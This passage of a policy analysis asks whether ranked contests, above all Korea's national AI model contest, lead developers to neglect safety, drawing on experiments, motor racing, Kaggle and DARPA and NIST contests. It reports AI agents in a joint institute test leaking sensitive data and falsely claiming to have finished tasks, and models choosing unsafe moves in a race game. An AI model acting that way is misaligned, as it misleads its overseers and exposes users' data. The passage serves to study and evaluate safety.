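Upstage published no comparable safety score in its main results. Its tables list 30 benchmarks for Solar Open and 25 for Solar Open 2, none of them a safety test. Upstage also compared Solar Open 2 with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 835 turns of Korean conversation, using judges who didn't know which model had written which answer. Solar Open 2 won 44.1% of the turns and lost 26.6%, and safety was one of the three aspects where its lead was largest. Upstage attributed the safety lead to the model's better grasp of which requests count as harmful under Korean norms, but a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from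 a model that has this grasp.

SK Telecom announced that its model, A.X K1, scored 9.2 out of 10 on the national benchmark in round one, level with LG's model and ahead of the other three teams. Those three included Naver Cloud and NC AI, which left the contest after that round. But the scores combine safety with mathematics, knowledge and other subjects, so the two teams that left may have done better on safety than the teams that stayed. The limitations section of the model card, as copied in AlphaNeural's *A.X K1*, warns users about false information, unreliable reasoning traces and uneven performance across languages, but not about misuse.

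Safety was among the strengths that Ahn listed the four teams as emphasising in round two, but the companies measured it on benchmarks they had developed themselves. Rivals can check one another's scores by comparing results only when they can all run the same test. Ahn made this comparison for capability scores. SK Telecom, LG and Upstage had each tested some of the same foreign models on public benchmarks without seeing one another's results, and in five cases their scores differed by at most one point. In the one case where LG had copied a score from the model's developer instead of measuring it, the score was 3 points higher than SK Telecom's measurement.

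### Dangerous capabilities and open release

LG and Upstage reported safety tests of the answers their models give, but not of what the models could do if they did not refuse. K-EXAONE's benchmarks fall into nine groups, including mathematics, coding and safety, but none is for dangerous capabilities. Upstage's two lists have no such test either.

This gap matters more for models that anyone can download. According to LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. SK Telecom (2026) used the same licence for A.X K2. If a user retrains such a model to refuse fewer requests, a high KGC-Safety score from before the retraining no longer shows how it behaves.

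Motif, the team eliminated in August, used a more restrictive licence. Ahn noted that it had released the beta version of Motif 3 for research and non-commercial use only. The licence may protect Motif's business, but a criminal who has the weights can ignore it.

People do download these models. Ahn counted 30,938 downloads of A.X K1 in a month, compared with 44,964 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a well-known Chinese model. Some were probably automatic or repeated downloads, so the number of users is likely smaller.

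### What the Korean AI Safety Institute tested

The Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, helps with the national benchmark and also tests models outside the contest. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the subjects of the tests but gave no results, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026). The main exception to this secrecy was Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao, which the institute had evaluated publicly with Korea's telecommunications standards body.

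People in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to publish its results because they would expose the gap between the leading foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the contest. The institute belongs to a research body under the science ministry, and the ministry runs the contest. Publishing a bad result for a team the ministry was funding would embarrass the ministry.

On 15 June the institute released its first report with detailed figures, which covered a joint test with Singapore's safety institute. The two institutes gave AI agents ordinary instructions and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Some agents looked up or passed on information they should have protected, even though they were good at the task. Others claimed to have finished a task when they had not used the tool it required. The report identified the models only by letters, so customers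 can't use it to find out which one to avoid.

The contest's index scores models on completing office and banking tasks, but the joint test showed that a model can do such tasks well and still handle data badly. A team could therefore gain points by improving its agent's performance without making it safer to use.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised in June to publish as much as possible about future tests unless the company being tested refused. A team with a poor result has the most reason to refuse, especially just before an evaluation, so the published results could make the contestants look safer than they are. The ministry could prevent this by making publication a condition of support.

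By October the institute was testing new Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents, according to Jeong Hyun-jung (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The companies' benchmark lists do not include these dangerous-capability tests. The institute does not appear to have published such results for any contest model by name.

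Researchers outside the institute also have new tests. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개* that the telecommunications company KT and its partners released XL-SafetyBench in June, with 5,500 items covering ten countries. It measures both a model's safety and how well the model recognises each country's norms and sensitivities. Digital Today's *KT unveils Korean culture-focused AI safety benchmark KSAFE-MM* describes a second test, for models that handle images and sound as well as text. It covers Korean problems such as rental-deposit fraud. Outsiders could use both tests to compare the contest models on questions that the contestants did not write, although KT competes with SK Telecom for customers.

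### What the AI Basic Act requires

A law can give teams a reason to do safety work that earns no points. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main safety duty applies to developers of very large systems, which a government decree currently defines as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry.

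The contest models are far below this threshold. LG used 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations for K-EXAONE's main training run, about 1.5% of the threshold, and SK Telecom budgeted about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for A.X K1, or 2.5%. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. By this estimate, LG would have had to train K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 37 billion active parameters, on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, compared with the 11 trillion it used for the first K-EXAONE.

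Other duties in the Act depend on how a company uses AI. A company that offers generative AI must tell its users so and label the output, which does little to make a model safer. Providers of AI for high-impact purposes, such as medical care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. These duties can apply to a contest model once someone builds it into such a service. A hospital or bank may then ask the developer for evidence of safety, which would give the developer a commercial reason to produce some. The incentive is still weak, because the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

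The Act may also influence companies that its main safety duty does not cover. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), published months before the law took effect, describes a risk assessment method based partly on an analysis of the Act.

### Did the contest change how much safety work the teams did?

LG provides the clearest comparison of one company before and after it entered the contest. Its score on KGC-Safety, LG's own test, rose from 58.0 for EXAONE 4.0 to 96.1 for K-EXAONE. One would expect the score to fall if the contest had led LG to abandon safety training. LG did at least enough of that training during the contest to do well on this test.

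But the contest may not have caused the rise. K-EXAONE is about seven times larger than EXAONE 4.0. LG prepared the new model as the AI Basic Act was about to take effect, and LG may have written the test with that model in mind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5 without entering any Korean contest, so a developer can reach this level for other reasons. LG might also have done even more safety work with a secure grant. The score measures how the model answers requests, while tournament theory predicts larger cuts in less visible work, such as server security.

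Comparing the first and second rounds would not answer the question either, because the teams' reward for safety barely changed. The ministry kept safety at roughly 2 points in 100.

There is also little sign that the contest removed the least careful teams. Motif finished just behind LG on the national benchmark in round two, but the benchmark covered safety and six other subjects, so Motif could have done better or worse than LG on safety. Motif also had only about 30 people, so if it did less safety work than its rivals, its size could explain the difference as well as the contest could.

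Two large companies outside the contest, KT and Kakao, provided some safety evidence that the contestants did not. KT published its risk assessment method and two benchmarks that others can use, and Kakao took part in a public evaluation by the safety institute. The contest may have drawn the contestants' attention away from safety, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Companies outside the contest have less to lose from a bad result, and KT may see safety testing as a way to win business customers. LG, a contestant, also developed a safety benchmark during the contest.

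Safety budgets would be better evidence. If LG, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao disclosed the staff time and compute they devoted to safety each quarter from early 2025, researchers could check whether the effort of the two contestants, LG and SK Telecom, fell relative to that of the other two after the contest began, and whether it fell further just before each evaluation. The safety institute could also test the results more fairly by running the same unpublished prompts on each company's older and newer models.

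## Do ranked competitors cut corners in experiments and in other fields?

Ranked competitors sometimes cut corners, but there is little evidence that ranking causes this. People in a simulated AI race chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Racing drivers may have driven more dangerously when prizes were most unequal, but in most of those races, larger prize gaps were associated with fewer hazards. Some Chinese counties seem to have become less polluted after provinces began ranking them on the environment as well as growth. None of these studies compares ranked competitors with similar people who did the same work without a ranking, and the Korean record lacks that comparison too.

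### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. Each participant faced one opponent. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more units of play money per round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine.

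The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Winners and tied players, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a nine-round race, these rules give a player the following average earnings:

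| Behaviour of the two players | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player makes one Unsafe move, the opponent none | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player always plays Unsafe, the opponent always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe move against a Safe opponent raises a player's earnings from 59 to 99 units, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Luck never overturns a small lead here, as it can in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. Players therefore have a very strong incentive to get slightly ahead, but if both keep playing Unsafe, they can end up with 7 units each.

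In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. At the 90% level, a winner who played Unsafe that often had about a 50% chance of losing everything. The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and they expected people to play Safe more often at the higher risk. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not.

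Participants played Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10% than at the higher risk levels. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level and 43% at the 90% level. The difference between risk levels was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people responded to the risk.

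### Rivals' moves and falling behind

The results that support the paper's title come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest pattern is that people played Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe in a roughly level race had 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if the opponent had just played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The planned regression, which allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, gave a multiplier of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than a response to the opponent.

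The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). In the same regression, a player who had just played Unsafe was slightly more likely to do so again when ahead. In simpler regressions that averaged over all situations, position made no clear difference.

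Players may also cut corners for a reason unrelated to fear of falling behind. Under the rules, a loser cannot suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. Real developers don't have this protection. A team that finishes last may still face lawsuits and lose clients if its model then leaks customers' data.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Two of its four strategies always make the same move, and the other two copy the opponent's last move. At its main setting, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three maximum risk levels, which range from 10% to 90%. Participants chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model came close to these rates only when its players chose largely at random, so it adds little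 evidence that race incentives drove people's choices.

The experiment's largest limitation is that every participant was in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han changed the risk but never removed the rival or the prize for winning. Some participants would probably have played Unsafe even without a race, because it paid more in every round. To measure the effect of the race, researchers would need a second group that played for the same money but received half the prize regardless of rank.

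Fernández Domingos and Han summarise earlier laboratory contests, including Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), as showing that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, when risk improves their relative performance, or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect varies with the rules and with people's earlier wins and losses. These results agree with the theory of why trailing teams gamble, but they concern gambling with one's own score, which is different from deciding to endanger other people.

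The AI race experiment doesn't test that decision either, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People who will gamble £2 of their own might refuse to expose strangers to harm, while a company might take more risk when the harm would fall on others. A company also decides more slowly than a participant in a 20-minute session, and its engineers, managers and lawyers may disagree. Its reputation lasts beyond the contest, whereas the participants were anonymous.

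If companies do copy their rivals' shortcuts, they can copy only the ones they see. Participants saw their opponent's last move. A team in a national contest can see that a rival released its model early, but usually not that the rival moved staff away from server security.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, with 60 player records for each of seven models. Fernández Domingos and Han were also among the researchers. The share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds differed greatly between models:

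| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three that consisted mostly of Safe moves.

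Some models responded to the level of risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 54% of rounds when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players.

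Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when alone in last place, as the falling-behind account would suggest. But when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, it played Unsafe more often when leading or tied for the lead than when alone in last place. Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe moves put a player in front, so leaders will often be players who were already taking more risks. Position made little difference to how GPT-5.4-nano played.

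The description of the executive affected Unsafe play much more than position did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let AI agents make such choices could therefore get very different levels of caution from the same agent under the same contest rules.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 97% of questions about the game's rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of play and 17% of those about expected earnings. The seven models in the main comparison may well understand the game better. Even so, a model that is told it is a company has no customers, staff or licence to lose, so the game's results are poor evidence about how companies behave.

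### Prize gaps and accidents in motor racing

Racing drivers compete for real money and face real danger. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. The gap in average prize money between the top 20 finishers and the drivers below them ranged from about $8,300 to $22,000. As a sign of dangerous driving, the study counted caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed and without overtaking while staff clear the track. Races averaged just under 40 caution laps.

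Drivers performed better as the prize gap grew, up to about the average gap of $11,400. Larger gaps made almost no further difference. Across all 28 races, the prize gap was unrelated to the number of caution laps.

Becker and Huselid then separated the races with very large gaps, above about $14,200, from the rest. Each extra $1,000 in the gap was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps in those races and about 5.5 fewer in the others. So in most races, drivers seem to have been more careful when more money was at stake.

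The increase in hazards is a fragile result. All but three races had prize gaps of about $8,000 to $13,000, so the finding depends on three races at most. Becker and Huselid also left out the Daytona race, which had by far the most prize money, and both effects on safety became considerably weaker when they included it. They warned readers to interpret the safety results very cautiously.

Drivers might take more care when the prize gap grows, because a crash often ruins a driver's chance of a good finish. A larger reward for finishing well is therefore also a larger reward for avoiding crashes. Officials can also order a reckless driver into the pits or off the track.

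An AI contest gives teams the same reason to be careful that racing drivers have only if a safety failure would make them lose points before the evaluation ends. In other respects, racing resembles work at a company more than a laboratory game does, because about 30 people work with each driver and prepare for races well in advance. But caution laps measure only what happens on the track, so they don't show whether a team skipped checks in the workshop.

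### Tuning for the score in machine-learning contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ranks entrants by how accurately their models predict. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) divided entrants' effort into two kinds. Creative effort uses expertise, such as estimating passengers' ages from their titles. Mechanistic effort follows a routine, such as trying many settings until the score rises. They use "performance manipulation" to mean that a contest leads someone to put in more mechanistic effort than they would have alone, but no more creative effort.

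Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 scripts from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021. Entrants whom Kaggle classed as experts used about 50% more creative techniques than the others and a similar number of mechanistic ones. Their scores were about 4% higher. The rankings therefore rewarded expertise to some extent, despite the scope for routine tuning.

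These data cannot show that contests cause manipulation, because every script came from a contest. That claim comes from a mathematical model in which less able entrants manipulate and the most able do not. The sample is also selective, since only about 3% of entries came with public code. Kaggle awards expert status based on the popularity of a person's published code, so some of the difference in creative techniques could reflect the kind of code other users like to read.

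Qiu and colleagues conclude from their model that giving more of the reward to top entrants reduces manipulation. As entrants aim for higher scores, each extra hour of routine tuning gains them less, so more of them turn to creative work.

This remedy works only if the neglected work raises the score, as creative effort does in the model. If safety work earns no points, a steeper prize would draw even more compute away from it, as in the 100-unit example.

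Kaggle splits its hidden test data to limit one form of tuning. During a contest, entrants typically see their scores on 70% of the data, but the final ranking uses the other 30%, so an entrant who has fitted a model too closely to the first part can drop in the ranking. Customers use companies' models after the contest and may notice that a high score was misleading, which is a further check that most Kaggle entrants don't face.

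### Officials who compete on several tasks

Chinese county governments resemble companies more than racing drivers or Kaggle entrants do, because their leaders direct large staffs and have legal duties. For years, provinces ranked counties mainly by economic output, and success improved the leaders' chances of promotion. From 2018, many provinces added other tasks, especially environmental protection, and began to reward the best counties at each task. Zhang (2023), in *Contest in Multitasking*, used this change to study 1,795 counties between 2001 and 2021. Provinces had classed 483 of them as economic counties and 390 as ecological ones.

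Zhang compared changes in output and pollution in each group with changes in other counties. Output in the economic counties was about 1.8% higher than expected from this comparison in the year of the change and 2.5% higher a year later. After that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the ecological counties, fine-particle pollution was about 5% higher than expected in the year of the change and 7% lower the year after. It returned to the expected level in the third year, then was 5% to 6% below it in the next two.

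The pollution result is less reliable than the output result. Pollution in the ecological counties was about 6% higher than expected in the year before the change, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

Zhang also checked whether officials had shifted effort from one task to the other. Pollution was about 1.7% higher in the counties classed as economic, which fits the theory that contestants neglect work that is rewarded less. The ecological counties showed no clear loss of output, so competition on the environment may have reduced pollution without noticeable harm to growth, at least over these few years. The study doesn't show whether officials would have protected the environment better without ranking, since most provinces ranked their counties both before and after the change.

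The ecological counties could concentrate on the environment and still win because their province rewarded the best performers in each area. A careful AI team would not have that advantage in a contest like Korea's, where safety counted for about 2 of the 100 points in a single total score.

Pollution is also easier to check than most safety work. Zhang took the pollution figures from a research group at Dalhousie University, so a county could not improve its result in the study just by writing a better report. No outside group publishes comparable figures on how well AI developers protect their model weights or how hard they look for dangerous capabilities.

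## What happened to safety in earlier innovation prizes?

Some sponsors of earlier prizes paid entrants for being first and left them largely responsible for their own safety. Others tested entries for danger before the contest, or let rivals attack them. People died in the 1927 air races, but nobody can tell how many of those deaths the prizes caused.

| Contest | What earned the prize | Who could be hurt | What stopped unsafe entries |
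|---|---|---|---|
| Orteig Prize, 1919–1927 | The first non-stop flight between New York and Paris | Crews | Mostly the crews' own judgement |
| Dole Air Race, 1927 | Order of arrival in Hawaii | Crews, a passenger and searchers | Inspection of planes and tests of navigators |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Time over a city-like course, driven legally | People at the track | A qualifying event and remote stop switches |
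| Encryption contests, since 1997 | Security first, then speed and cost | Later users of the method | Public attacks by rivals and outsiders |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | Software flaws found and fixed | Users of software with a bad fix | Automatic tests, rivals' attacks and audits |

### Deaths in the 1927 air races

In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Six people died before Charles Lindbergh won the prize in May 1927. Two of the four men aboard René Fonck's overloaded plane died when it crashed on take-off in September 1926. Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster died on a test flight the following April, and Charles Nungesser and François Coli disappeared after leaving Paris in May.

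Four days after Lindbergh landed in Paris, the pineapple grower James Dole offered $25,000 and $10,000 for the first two planes to reach Hawaii in a race from California. Ten people died: three airmen in crashes in the week before the start, five people who vanished during the race, and two who went searching for them. Of the eight planes at the start, two crashed on take-off, two turned back, two disappeared and two reached Hawaii.

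Inspectors for the Dole race examined the planes, tested the navigators, and barred one plane because it could not carry enough fuel. The organisers also postponed the start by four days because many crews were not ready. These measures may have prevented other deaths, but two crews still vanished.

Long flights over water were very dangerous in 1927 with or without a prize, so the sixteen deaths do not measure the effect of the prizes. In late August and early September, six people died aboard the *St. Raphael* and *Old Glory* in two more attempts to cross the Atlantic. Those crews also wanted to set records, but the Orteig Prize could not have motivated them, because Lindbergh had won it more than three months earlier.

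Flights to Hawaii offer a slightly better comparison. Two planes, one of them from the US Army, had made the crossing outside the race that summer, and both crews survived. Of the four planes in the race that got far enough to either arrive or vanish, two vanished. But if the race had no effect and two of these six planes were lost at random, both would be racers 40% of the time. The army crew also had better equipment than most racers, so even a larger difference could have come from the equipment rather than the race.

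A prize can increase deaths by making each flight more dangerous or by attracting more flights. Separating the two effects requires knowing how many people would have flown without the prize and how carefully they would have prepared.

It is also hard to say which choices sacrificed safety. Lindbergh flew alone, without a radio or parachute, partly to save weight. Leaving out the parachute removed a protection, but a lighter plane could carry more fuel, and running out of fuel over the ocean was one of the main dangers.

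These races are also a poor guide to AI contests, because most of the people who died had chosen to take part, whereas a careless AI developer mainly endangers others.

### A qualifying event for driverless cars

The Urban Challenge put strangers at risk more directly, since its vehicles shared the road with human drivers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final on 3 November 2007 at a disused air base in California. Driverless vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying Californian traffic law. They had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions among about 50 cars driven by professionals. The top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

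DARPA required every vehicle to carry a remote stop switch, and staff followed the vehicles so that they could use it. The vehicles carried no passengers, and no members of the public were on the course.

Before the final, 35 teams took part in a qualifying event in which their vehicles had to merge into moving traffic, find a route around blocked roads and deal with four-way junctions. DARPA had planned for up to 20 finalists but admitted only 11, because it did not think the other vehicles could drive safely enough. A team therefore had to meet DARPA's safety standard to reach the final, even if it ranked in the top 20.

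Six of the 11 teams finished. Carnegie Mellon University won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech. DARPA took several vehicles off the course, including a large truck that had nearly driven into a building, and the cars from Cornell and MIT collided at low speed. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Teams had good reason to take care in this contest, because a vehicle that hit a barrier in qualifying lost its chance at $2 million. They also had reason to avoid excessive caution, since a car that waited indefinitely at a junction could not finish.

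Judges could also see most of the danger immediately. If a car drifts into the wrong lane, an official beside the road will notice. Harmful behaviour in a language model is easier to miss, so an AI qualifying event would need people who search for it.

### Contests in which rivals attack the entries

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used this kind of search to choose encryption methods. It invites designers to publish their methods in full, and then anyone may try to break them. Over several years, NIST drops the weaker candidates and adopts one or more of the rest as national standards.

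Security was NIST's most important criterion in the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard, which began in 1997. Fifteen candidates entered the first round. A group of cryptographers that included designers of the rival entries Serpent and Twofish found a serious weakness in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it.

Rivals had the skill to find such flaws and reasons to look, because a successful attack removed a competitor and made a good academic paper. Outsiders could check the mathematics, so a designer could not discredit a competing method with a vague complaint.

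Once several candidates had survived these attacks, other qualities mattered more. NIST judged that Serpent had a high security margin, meaning it would probably withstand much better attacks than those then known. It called the margin of another finalist, Rijndael, adequate. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, which was fast on many kinds of hardware. Although security was the main criterion, designers had limited reason to exceed the level that satisfied the judges.

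Some candidates failed very late. In 2016 NIST began a contest for methods that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and the following year it accepted 69 entries. One of these, a digital signature method called Rainbow, reached the final group. In February 2022, more than four years after its designers entered it, Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. Beullens had helped design a rival that NIST had already dropped.

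The failure of SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, was a bigger surprise. NIST moved it into a fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011.

A quicker contest might have made Rainbow or SIKE a standard before anyone found these attacks. NIST could wait because it set no six-month deadlines, and it kept candidates based on different kinds of mathematics so that one discovery would not break them all. Few people depended on the entries during the contest. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet traffic, but they combined it with an established method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed anyone's data.

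The designers' stakes also differed from those in a state-funded AI contest. NIST paid no prize money, and teams it eliminated did not lose their processors or funding. Designers wanted to win for their reputations, but they could usually continue their work if they lost.

### What DARPA learned from an earlier security contest

DARPA has run two contests in which machines find and fix flaws in software. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, each finalist's system defended its own copies of a set of programs and attacked its rivals' copies. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) describe how they designed the scoring and how teams responded to it.

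A team's score for each program was the product of three terms:

availability × security × success in proving flaws.

Availability measured whether the program still worked and ran at a reasonable speed. Without that term, a team could have achieved perfect security with a program that did nothing. In the qualifying round, a team that fixed the flaw perfectly and proved it existed scored 4, one that only fixed it scored 2, and one that only proved it existed scored 0.

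The rules of the final gave teams a reason to leave flaws unfixed. Installing a fixed program took it out of service for a round, during which it scored nothing. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate the losses that downtime causes in real life. If a team attacked nobody, a working program earned it 2 points per round, or 1 point if a rival broke the program. A team that fixed a program in advance was therefore certain to lose 2 points, while a team that waited would lose nothing unless an attack succeeded, and 3 points if it then fixed the program straight away.

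Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 programs, so waiting to patch lowered scores by at most about 0.7 points on average. Some teams postponed their fixes, and Price and colleagues concluded that patching only after an attack would have produced higher scores.

Although the contest was about security, several teams deliberately made programs less secure because it might help them against their competitors. Rivals could download and reuse one another's fixed programs, so these teams inserted back doors that only they knew how to use. The back doors did no damage in the contest because no rival put an altered program into service.

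Other teams found a way around the limits on memory and processing time, which were meant to favour precise repairs over general protections. The organisers had padded the small programs with unnecessary data and calculations, so teams removed the padding and used the space and time saved for general protections. This did not make the programs more dangerous, but the limits failed to produce the precise repairs their designers had wanted.

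### From 42 teams to seven

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest in *SoK*, using the organisers' data and interviews with all the finalists. Many of the researchers belonged to the winning team, other finalist teams or the organiser, so they knew the systems well but were not outsiders.

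The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million. A year later the top three received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). If the seven finalists had been equally strong, each could have expected to win another $1.2 million, so surviving the semifinal was worth about $3.2 million. Well over half of that was the $2 million award, which a team kept even if it finished last.

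For the final, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and no team used up either amount. Teams were short of engineers' time. In *Two-year Recap*, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug who writes as lkmidas recalls that the team set aside coursework and other research to prepare. Making a system more reliable therefore left less time for finding more flaws.

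### Points for speed and accuracy

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gave teams 2 points for proving a flaw existed with an input that reliably crashed the program, 6 for a working patch, and 1 for correctly judging someone else's report of a flaw. Teams could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw, but they lost points for a wrong link.

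These awards shrank with time. DARPA multiplied each proof, patch and verdict by

0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time),

which falls from 1 at the start of the period to 0.5 at the deadline. A patch was worth 6 points at once, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the end.

This gave teams a reason to test less. Suppose a team has a patch at the start that it thinks is 80% likely to be valid. Testing it for a tenth of the available time lowers the patch's value from 6 points to 5.7. Testing therefore raises the team's expected score only if it lifts the chance of a valid patch above about 84%.

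The accuracy multiplier worked in the other direction. For each challenge, a piece of software with its own time limit, DARPA calculated the share of a team's submissions that were accurate, r, and multiplied all its points for that challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴.

With 90% accuracy, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so the team loses almost nothing. With 50% accuracy, it is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the team loses about 6% of its points. It would have lost half if the multiplier were the accuracy rate itself.

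Suppose a team has proved one flaw, patched it and linked the two, all at the start of the period. It has three accurate submissions and 12 points. If it then submits invalid patches, its score changes as follows:

| Invalid patches | Accuracy | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 11.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 11.25 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.684 | 8.20 |

The first bad guess lowers the score by 0.05 points, whereas a correct guess at the deadline would add 3. The guess is worth making even if it has only a 2% chance of being right. After two bad guesses, a third is worth making only if it has at least about a 12% chance of being right. The multiplier therefore heavily penalized submitting many bad patches but did little to discourage an occasional one.

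The accuracy multiplier discouraged guessing least when a team had found nothing in a challenge, because zero points multiplied by a low accuracy rate is still zero. Such a team could submit any number of doubtful patches to that challenge without losing anything. Trailing teams in an elimination tournament have a similar reason to gamble.

Teams chose different levels of risk. Three teams never submitted a patch without first proving the flaw, according to *AIxCC finals* (2025), which the runner-up, Trail of Bits, based partly on interviews with the other finalists. Theori, a security company, was willing to submit up to two unproven patches for each proven one. In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that their team let its system submit up to five patches for the same flaw, although DARPA gave no extra points for duplicates and counted them as inaccurate.

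### How rivals tested the patches

A team could easily write a patch that stopped the one crash it knew about but left the flaw in place. To prevent this, DARPA tested each patch against every input that any team had found for the same flaw, as well as the organisers' own inputs. If any of these inputs still crashed the program, the patch earned nothing. The patch also had to leave the program's normal functions working.

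Rivals therefore had a reason to look for weaknesses in one another's work, as in NIST's contests. Trail of Bits describes a system that checked new crash inputs against existing patches and submitted inputs that might break other teams' patches. This carried little risk, because DARPA did not penalise a team for sending several valid inputs for one flaw. Every team also had a reason to test its own patches more thoroughly, since it could not know what its rivals had found.

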